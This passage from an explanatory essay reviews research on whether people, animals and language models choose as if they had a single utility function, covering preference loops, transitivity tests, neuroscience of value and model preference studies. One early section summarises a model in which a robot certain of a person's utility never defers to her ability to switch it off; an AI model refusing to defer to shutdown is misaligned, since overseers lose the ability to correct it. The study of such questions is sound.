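Φ( [td₁ + (1 − t)d₂] / (τ|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The apparent errors are more common when the two functions disagree. The collector never picks the painting less a dollar over the painting itself, because both functions rank the painting higher. If she had one function and the same amount of random error in every choice, she would occasionally make that mistake. An observer could look for this difference, but it would take many repeated choices between many pairs.

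Misreading a person's choices can affect how an assistant treats them. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot can act on its own, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. If the robot is certain about her utility function and thinks she makes random errors, it never defers, because her errors could only make the result worse. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. It never deferred if it kept only its best estimate of her utility function, but sometimes did if it tracked its uncertainty.

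They recommend letting people say they can't compare two options, which developers usually don't allow when collecting preferences to train language models. The proof covers only one way of settling such choices, though they say other random methods have the same effect.

### A good fit that doesn't carry over

A utility function can also fit one kind of choice very well but fail to predict another kind of behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Following a method from Mazeika and colleagues, they asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were either political policies or numbers of animals or people saved, with the people identified by religion or nationality.

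For each model and type of outcome, they fitted a utility function in which the model is more likely to choose the higher-utility outcome when the difference in utility is larger. They had set aside 5% of the pairs for testing. The functions predicted the choices in these pairs with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never less than 88.9%. Some of the comparisons were probably easy, such as whether to save 1,000 people or one. The models also had to pick an option every time, so the test could not show whether they had gaps in their preferences.

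Zhou and Ackerman then used the outcomes as prizes. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for a prize from the top third of its own ranking and another for a prize from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the prizes, and the majority decided the winner.

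There were 8,400 comparisons. More than half ended in ties, which the researchers left out of the win rates. They ran the other tests in the table to check that the models could change the quality of their writing and that the judges would notice:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the first text | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
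| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Prize the model ranks high | Ordinary charitable prize | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The models wrote no better for prizes they ranked highly. Urging them to do their best did improve their work over the same ordinary prompt (last row), which suggests that they weren't already writing as well as they could. Larger gaps in utility between the prizes made no reliable difference. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

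The models may have treated the prizes as fictional. The effect of harmful prizes shows that they didn't ignore prizes altogether, but training to avoid harmful requests could explain that effect. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. An observer should therefore test a fitted utility function on the kind of behaviour they need to predict.

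### What clarity can justify

The argument from clarity works best as advice to designers. If a designer writes a short weighted sum into the refund program and the program actually uses it to choose, an auditor can check how it trades one goal against another and predict its decisions. A committee that requires unanimity is less predictable when its members disagree, because an observer knows only that the committee has no preference between the options.

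But several functions can sometimes be easier to understand than one. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that should obey instructions to shut down or keep running, whatever task it is doing. They give it two utilities, one for obeying and one for the task, and rank obeying first, as the delivery robot's utilities for injuries and parcels were ranked. An observer who knows nothing about the task can still predict that the robot will obey. If the two utilities were added together instead, the observer would need to check, whenever someone added a task, that the bonus for obeying was still large enough to outweigh it.

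A single utility function can usefully describe an agent that wasn't designed to have one if the function is simple and predicts the behaviour that matters. But people's need for a clear description is not evidence that the agent works that way. Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will write down their goals as utility functions is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

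## Whether people and animals choose as if they had one utility function

Nobody designed people or animals around a utility function, so only experiments can show whether one describes their choices. A reliable preference loop would rule out any function that gives each option a fixed number. But people often answer the same question differently when asked again, so an apparent loop may come from a slip or a change of mind. Most research on loops is about how to distinguish such loops from reliable ones.

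### Gambles that lead people in a circle

The psychologist Amos Tversky built five gambles to produce a loop. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, made the prize fall slightly at each step while the chance of winning rose:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7 in 24 | $1.46 |
| b | $4.75 | 8 in 24 | $1.58 |
| c | $4.50 | 9 in 24 | $1.69 |
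| d | $4.25 | 10 in 24 | $1.77 |
| e | $4.00 | 11 in 24 | $1.83 |

He showed the chances as slices of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose e.

Tversky held a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight who mostly followed this pattern. They came once a week for five weeks, until each had chosen 20 times between every pair. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed at least one loop, always in the predicted direction. One student, for example, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Another student described the rule exactly in an interview, but didn't think it would lead to a loop.

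The experiment shows that loops can occur, but it gives little evidence of how common they are. In a new group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern in a single session with these gambles, and only six did when Tversky doubled the differences between the chances.

He thought the same thing happens outside the laboratory. A buyer who means to spend $2,089 on a basic car adds power steering for $78, a radio for $47, power brakes for $64 and so on, because each price seems negligible. When the total reaches $2,593, the buyer would rather have the basic car.

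People may compare options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages. Tversky also proved that, with three or more attributes, they are sure to avoid loops only if each advantage counts in proportion to the difference in subjective value. They then make the same choices as if they had added up each option's value separately, as a single utility function does. Anyone who ignores small differences or gives large ones extra weight will have a loop among some set of options. Tversky doubted that this makes people irrational, because such shortcuts save effort and usually work well when nobody has arranged the options to exploit them.

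### Changing one's mind without a loop

A person's majority choices can form a loop even if their preferences never do on any given day. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the places ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. None of these rankings contains a loop, but over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

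Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether some mixture of loop-free rankings could have produced a person's choices. Write p(A over B) for the share of the time the person picks A over B. For any three options, a mixture must satisfy

p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1.

The professor passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. A colleague who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. The two 90% preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and any loop-free ranking in which both hold also puts A above C, so the colleague should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The test can therefore fail someone whose majority choices follow a consistent order (A, then B, then C) and pass someone whose majority choices form a loop.

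When all choices are between two options and there are at most five options in total, some mixture is guaranteed to fit if every set of three options passes this test. Six of Tversky's eight students broke the inequality at least once, but chance variation could easily explain the violations of all but one of them. The student described above broke it six times. For gambles a, d and e, the sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is not far over the limit given that there were 20 choices per pair.

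Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with updated prizes, two more sets of gambles and 18 students they had not screened. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two failed significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce about that many failures. In simulations, the test detected 77% of artificial cases that no mixture could explain, but it could miss a mild loop. Birds did worse in an earlier study that the team reanalysed, where four of 12 failed.

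A mixture of rankings already departs from one fixed utility function. If the professor had a single function and her mistakes were equally likely to favour either option, she would pick the better place at least half the time in every pair, and her majority choices could not form a loop. To explain a loop, an observer needs three functions, one for each building, or one function that takes the building into account.

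The test can also mislead in both directions. A person who had a loop half the time and the reverse loop the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass. A person with one fixed ranking can fail by making more mistakes on some pairs than on others. All these experiments forced people to pick an option. As Regenwetter and colleagues point out, this hides indifference and gaps in people's preferences, so the results don't show whether those preferences are complete.

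### Using the time people take

Choice frequencies alone can't distinguish a preference loop from uneven mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also uses response times. People choose more slowly when they find two options nearly equal, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference at that moment.

The method assumes that each choice depends on a number measuring how strongly the person favours x over y at that moment. They pick x if the number is positive and y if it is negative, and they answer faster the further it is from zero. The number varies around an average, which counts as the true preference. Suppose that, for every time limit, the answers given within it are x at least as often as y. Then, however far from zero we set a cutoff, numbers at or beyond it are positive at least as often as negative, so the average must favour x or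 be zero. This reasoning requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors, meaning the deviations from the true preference, except that they average to zero.

If a person draws a different utility function each time they choose, the average strength of their preference for x over y is the average utility of x minus the average utility of y. These average utilities form a single function, so the average preferences can't contain a loop.

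Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments, in which 60 people made 960 choices each and 30 people made 200 relevant choices each. One person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the 35% chance over the 41% chance in 60%. The response times confirmed all three preferences, so the person's preferences formed a loop.

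On average, the method could determine every preference in 21% of the possible loops in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of these, 19% in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one were actual loops. Most involved a series of small trade-offs that the person would not accept all at once, as with Tversky's car buyer.

This is better evidence for real loops than choice frequencies, but it depends on the link between how quickly people choose and how strong their preference is. If the professor took equally long over every answer, whichever building she was in, the method would wrongly indicate a loop. The link is well established in general, though it may not hold equally for every person and pair of options. The experimenters also picked lotteries likely to produce loops, as Butler and Pogrebna did in the study described earlier, so the percentages don't measure how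 often people have loops in everyday life. Even with these lotteries, most of the settled cases fit a ranking.

### A common scale in the brain

People who usually choose as if they had a utility function might still not have one in their brains. Neuroscientists have looked for it mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons there while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, for example, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. The experimenters could then put the value of every offer on one scale and compare these values with the neurons' activity.

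*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes the three groups of cells found in such experiments. Some cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, some track which juice the monkey chooses, and some track the value of the chosen juice, whichever it is. The last group looks most like a common scale, because its cells would respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple.

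Brain scans also suggest that people value different things on a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions that idea, but it reports that the same brain regions respond to the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. One of these regions tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces. In a 2012 review of such studies, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher concluded that the brain converts different rewards into a common currency.

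Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not represent value at all. When a neuron's activity rises and falls with value, supporters of the common scale say that the neuron encodes value. But the experimenters inferred the values from the monkey's choices, so anything that helps produce those choices, or results from them, will tend to vary with value too. A cell that tracked how eagerly the monkey was about to drink, for example, could give the same recording. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may instead learn directly which action to take, or use rules of thumb, like the one Tversky's students followed, that compare options without giving each one a number.

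Changing the activity is a stronger test than recording it. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that electrically stimulating the region affects monkeys' choices, so activity there helps cause them. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found that rats chose as before when researchers switched off the medial part of the region. The studies involved different species and parts of the cortex, so both could be right.

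*Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) points out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between rewards whose value they have already experienced. The paper discusses the alternative that this region predicts what will happen next. Stimulating a region that makes predictions would presumably change choices too, so the stimulation results don't settle whether the region signals values or makes predictions.

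Even if the common scale exists, the values that options have on it change. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) notes that neurons in the region respond less to the smell associated with a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. An animal could therefore compare everything on one scale at any moment and still rank the same two juices differently an hour later.

### Loops that help an animal survive

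An animal's best choice depends on its reserves and on what it can expect to find next. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that an animal following the best strategy for survival and reproduction can therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. An option that the animal doesn't take now may protect it against a run of bad luck later, so the future it can expect depends on which pair of options it has. For instance, a bird with a reliable source of food nearby can try a richer but riskier one, because it can return to the reliable source if its reserves run low.

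The time it takes to eat something can have a similar effect, according to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a summary of later work by McNamara, Houston and Pete Trimmer. Suppose a bird wants as much food as possible and finds two of these three items at once:

| Item | Units of food | Minutes to eat | Minutes it stays if left |
|---|---|---|---|
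| Snail | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Moth | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Fly | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the bird finds the snail and the moth, it can eat only one, because the other will be gone by the time it finishes. It takes the snail. With the moth and the fly, it can again eat only one, and it takes the moth. But if it finds the fly and the snail, it should start with the fly, because the snail will still be there two minutes later and the bird will get 8 units in all. An observer who records only the first item eaten will see a loop: snail over moth, moth over fly, and fly over snail.

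The bird has one utility function throughout, the total amount of food. The loop disappears once we treat "a fly now and a snail later" as a different outcome from "a fly". Anyone can check whether the snail is still there, so this redescription isn't arbitrary.

Experiments on animals also tend to change the animals, because researchers can tell people what the options are, but animals have to learn by trying them. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) explains that an animal trained with one set of options may end up hungrier than an animal trained with another, and that this difference in hunger can look like an irrational effect of the options themselves.

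*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) deliberately varied the animals' hunger. When full, a monkey named Ada made several preference loops among foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread. But Ada chose only twice between each pair, and a monkey that hardly wants any of the food may be choosing almost at random. Greater consistency when hungry fits a single utility function in which the differences between foods shrink as the animal fills up.

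Preference loops in animals can also arise from how they sense the options, without hunger or competing goals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans* (2019) reports that a tiny worm prefers one odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, at doses the researchers chose to produce this result. They ruled out differences in ranking between worms as the cause. They trace the loop to the way odours alter each other's effects inside single sensory neurons, so that the presence of one option changes how the worm senses the other.

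### Several utilities or one that changes

A utility function that depends on the animal's state can always reproduce the choices that several utilities would produce, so an observer has to measure the state independently, for example by weighing the animal or noting which building the professor is in. If the choices then fit one ranking whenever the state and the expected options are the same, a single state-dependent function is the simpler description. The animal may still have separate drives for food and water, but its choices are no evidence that they compete in a way one function can't describe.

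Changes in state, such as hunger or mood, are a less convincing explanation for the loops in Tversky's students. He mixed up the order of the pairs, so these changes could not easily have lined up with particular comparisons, and the students who had loops kept producing them over five weeks. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found loops with a similar pattern. The size of the difference in prize or probability changes between comparisons, and a function that scores each gamble separately can't respond to that.

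Separate utilities for money and probability, combined by a rule that ignores small differences, describe these choices better. Like the majority vote in May's experiment on marriage partners, this rule allows loops, so its better fit doesn't support the model of a committee that requires unanimity, which rules loops out. Such a committee would have gaps in its preferences, which only experiments that let people decline to choose could detect.

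## Whether trained AI models behave as if they had one utility function

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without tiring, so researchers can measure its choices more thoroughly than a person's. Developers often train these models with a single reward that scores their responses, but that reward doesn't determine how the finished model will compare a kayak with a fall in world poverty, or whether such comparisons will fit one ranking.

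### Fitting one noisy utility

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Many models favour one letter, so the researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times each.

They then fitted a utility function with noise. Each outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ² of its own. The probability of choosing x over y is

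Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time.

This function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For the largest models, three outcomes drawn at random formed a preference loop less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

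The evidence on completeness is weaker because this was also a forced choice. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" whether the car or the $3,000 came first, but reliably chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed answer as indifference, and counting it as a fifty-fifty split makes the fitted utilities predict choices better. But the three amounts are too far apart to distinguish indifference from a gap in GPT-4o's preferences. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would have a gap, like the collector with her painting and piano.

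### Choosing tasks and portfolios

Mazeika's outcomes were hypothetical, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work on it.

Loops were again rarer in more capable models. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the chance of a loop was −0.67. Some of this came from position bias, because if a model always picks the first option and the experimenter shuffles the order, its choices form loops as often as random ones. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. For the work tasks, a similar exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

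Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a loop is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the worry is exploitation, since a trader can choose the order of the options. But the filtered figures are better evidence of whether capable models rank tasks more consistently or have merely lost a habit of picking the first option. Zhou and Ackerman's essay competitions also showed that a model with an orderly ranking doesn't necessarily work harder for the outcomes it prefers.

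A narrower test gave cleaner results. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios at a time, each described only by its expected return and the standard deviation of its returns, a measure of risk. Whenever a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. Eleven models passed between 95.7% and 100% of these checks, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7%. A simple function, expected return minus a penalty for risk, described most models' choices well, and every model was averse to risk.

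The strength of these preferences was less stable than their order. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models strongly favoured one letter. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from the transitivity checks by averaging over both orders. In another test, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. If each portfolio had a fixed utility and the usual kind of noise, the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other would have stayed the same, but they shifted in every model. Gemma 4 31B's average score on this test corresponded to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds.

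### Making an option better step by step

All these tests compare a fixed set of options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked at what happens when one option improves. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. One series might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. After checks to remove doubtful cases, 100 of these seven-version series remained.

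The researchers compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4, it should choose step 5 over any given statement at least as often as it chooses step 4. The comparisons produced 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of a ladder and a statement, and a curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next.

The models had little trouble ranking the steps directly. On average, they picked the better of two steps 97.3% of the time. Yet only 59.5% of their curves passed. The table gives the pass rates for models tested both with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate thoughts before answering:

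| Model | Curves without a fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped more than size. Nano with reasoning had fewer reversals than the full-sized model without it, and Mini did better than the full-sized model in both columns. Outside that family, reasoning helped only slightly, and it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent benefit on a different test, in which models that reasoned complied better with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

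The pass rate is strict in that a single changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fall. Most of the failures were small, and on average the closest curve without any falls fitted the data very well. The pass rate is also lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. A flat curve makes sense if the fixed statement is far better than every step of the ladder, but it can also mean that the model doesn't respond to the improvement at all. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and notably flat curves, and with reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend.

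### How a ranking can fit the majority and miss the percentages

A reversal on a ladder does not necessarily create a preference loop. If a model chooses step 4 over some statement 90% of the time and step 5 over the same statement 80% of the time, it still prefers both steps to the statement. The reversal is still a problem for a single noisy utility function, which must fit the percentages as well as which option wins.

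Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This requirement follows if each option has a fixed utility and the same amount of random noise. A's utility is then at least as high as B's, so the model must pick A over C at least as often as it picks B over C. C's utility is no higher than B's, so the model must also pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B.

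Now suppose the model has two rankings instead, and answers by ABC 60% of the time and by CAB 40% of the time. Both rankings put A above B, so it always picks A over B. It picks B over C and A over C 60% of the time each. The majority choices follow the order A, B, C without a loop, but the choice rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which here requires the model to pick A over C every time.

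A single utility function that ranks A above B and B above C correctly predicts the majority choice in all three pairs. Mazeika and colleagues scored their fitted utilities by whether they predicted the more common choice in each pair. A model could therefore show high accuracy and few loops even if its choices came from a mixture of rankings, like the one Regenwetter and colleagues considered for people.

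In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the stronger requirement on seven models with publicly available parameters. They had the models compare pairs of items within four sets of 50: people a runaway car might hit (choosing whom to sacrifice), jokes, US cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life). They presented every pair in four wordings and both orders.

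In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than one ranking with equal noise could explain. They remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. Some violations were loops. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

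Chawla and colleagues count Mazeika's model among those that this test rejects, but Mazeika's model allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A and B have average utilities of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.2, while C has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The model predicts that A is chosen over B 96% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C only 69%. These choices come from a single utility ranking, yet they violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to be chosen over C at least 96% of the time. The result therefore rules out a single utility function with equal noise for every option, but not one whose noise differs between options.

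### Counting the orderings

To describe the remaining structure, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the model first draws ordering k with probability πₖ. It then picks item i over item j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)),

where θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ordering k. The first term covers the cases in which the model in effect tosses a coin, which happens with probability αₖ. The second is the Bradley–Terry rule from preference training, applied to one ordering at a time.

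An ordering that the model hardly ever uses should count for little, so they report an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). Two equally common orderings give 2. If one accounts for 90% of the answers and the other for 10%, the effective number is about 1.4. For three of the models, the fitting procedure worked reliably on all four tasks:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
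|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |

The number of orderings a model has depends on what it is judging. Gemma 4 31B has one for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. The highest counts are the least certain, because on simulated data the procedure recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. DeepSeek-R1 14B's figure of 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is therefore best read as "several".

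A mixture has more parameters than a single ordering, so it always fits its training data at least as well. Chawla and colleagues therefore withheld every comparison for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing answers. They repeated this for each fifth. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. They did not run the same test against a single utility function with unequal noise, which is the more serious alternative.

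They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no evidence for the orderings beyond the choices themselves. A rule that compares options attribute by attribute, like the one Tversky's students used, could also produce violations without a mixture of orderings.

### Competing values or confused facts

Questions about half-lives and city populations have right answers, so a model's different orderings on those tasks can't reflect different systems of value. DeepSeek-R1 14B seems to have had two incompatible estimates of Denver's population. It ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st in its most common ordering but third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of its answers. Triples that included Denver broke strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the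 task as a whole.

On the moral dilemmas, some orderings look more like values because one principle explains many comparisons. In data from human participants, the most common ordering, with 59% of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, favors saving law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors. Gemma 4 31B's only ordering resembles the first. Gemma 3 12B's two orderings are harder to interpret. For example, one favors saving pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers.

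The effective number of orderings can't distinguish a model with plural values from a muddled one, because it is the same kind of figure for both. Moral questions also have no answer key that would expose the muddle. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for signs of the separate orderings in the reasoning that models write out or in their internal activity. Until someone does this, a principle that holds across many items is the best available sign that an ordering reflects a value.

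### Order that appears when answers are pooled

A later study casts doubt on both the single ranking and the mixture. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. They used six sets of short scenarios at different levels of severity and showed each model every set in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, without repeated sampling.

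In 60% of these sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only 13% of the sets met a stricter standard, under which the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair. A mixture of rankings could explain the choices in only 22% of the sets. This counts against Chawla's account, because a mixture of rankings can always explain choices generated by a mixture of Bradley–Terry orderings.

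Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severities and both orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Gemini's averaged answers passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 separate sets did.

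Averaging can therefore create a ranking that none of the separate sets has. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options before fitting their utilities, and Chawla's mixture has no term for order or wording. Chawla's test with order and wording held fixed avoids this problem, but it shows only that one ranking with equal noise fails, not that a mixture succeeds. Wasson and colleagues tested models without reasoning, and reasoning might have made the answers less dependent on order. On present evidence, a single utility function summarises the average choices of capable models well but is much less reliable for any particular way of asking.

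### Values that depend on the situation

Shard theory would lead us to expect behavior that depends on the situation. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as an account of human values. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards built up and certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and over time these form a "friendship" shard. Because developers often train AI systems by reinforcement too, the theory might apply to them, as *shard theory is it true for humans* notes. On this view, training on one reward could leave a network with several values, each active in different situations.

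Turner and others looked for such values in a small network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. They used three distances in each maze to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

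This alone doesn't require several utility functions. A network that valued both the cheese and the corner, and valued each less the more steps away it was, would also choose differently in different mazes. That explanation fits less well with the finding that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Being close doesn't make cheese behind a wall quicker to reach, so nearness seems to have triggered the pursuit of cheese, much as shard theory describes.

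The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the replacement came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often drew the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself was more effective, so Mini and colleagues had not found every part of the network that pursues it. The study is good evidence that one trained network can contain a separable goal, but the network is tiny and its environment contains only two possible goals.

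The internal workings of language models are harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) also changed models' internal activity. They used the choices of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to fit a utility to each of several thousand tasks, then looked for a direction in each model's activity along which the utilities increased. When Gemma chose between two tasks, shifting its activity up along this direction for one task and down for the other moved the chance of choosing the first from about 1% to about 99%. Shifting the activity along a random direction had no effect.

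They then told the model to play other personas. An "evil" persona's utilities had a slight negative correlation (−0.15) with the ordinary assistant's. Yet the direction found in the assistant's choices still predicted the evil persona's preferences, with a modest correlation of 0.24, and it steered the choices of every persona they tried. A direction found in one persona's choices predicted that persona's preferences best, so the personas share only part of a common scale, on which the same task can rank high for one persona and low for another.

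This looks more like one mechanism whose values change with the context than a set of separate utilities, just as a monkey values juice less once it has drunk its fill. But Gilg and colleagues began by giving each task a single number per persona. This method can find where the model represents that number, but it would miss competing orderings within the same persona.

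## Whether competing sub-utilities make an agent more robust

Having several competing values does not necessarily benefit an agent. People who favour such designs often call them more robust, but the word covers three different abilities: adapting when the world changes, limiting the damage from a mistake in the objective, and resisting exploitation by outsiders or by one of the agent's own parts. A design can have one of these abilities without the others.

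### Four needs in a changing world

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested adaptation with a simulated agent that has four needs. Each need has a level, like the level of water or sugar in the blood, which starts at 0.5, drops by 0.004 at every step, and has a target of 5. The agent moves around a grid with a different resource in each corner, and each move raises the levels by the amounts of the resources on the new square. A square rich in one resource has little of the others, so the agent can't stay in one place for long.

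One version was a single neural network whose reward combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, or modules, each rewarded for a single need. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, and every network received the same information. Each module estimated its expected return from every possible move, and the agent made the move with the highest combined estimate. Each run lasted 30,000 steps, and the agents had to learn while their levels were falling.

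Learning agents usually start by moving at random and gradually do so less. The single learner did better the longer this random phase lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners even when it moved at random only 1% of the time from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices serve as exploration for the others. While the food module is directing the agent, for example, the water module learns about places it would never have chosen to visit.

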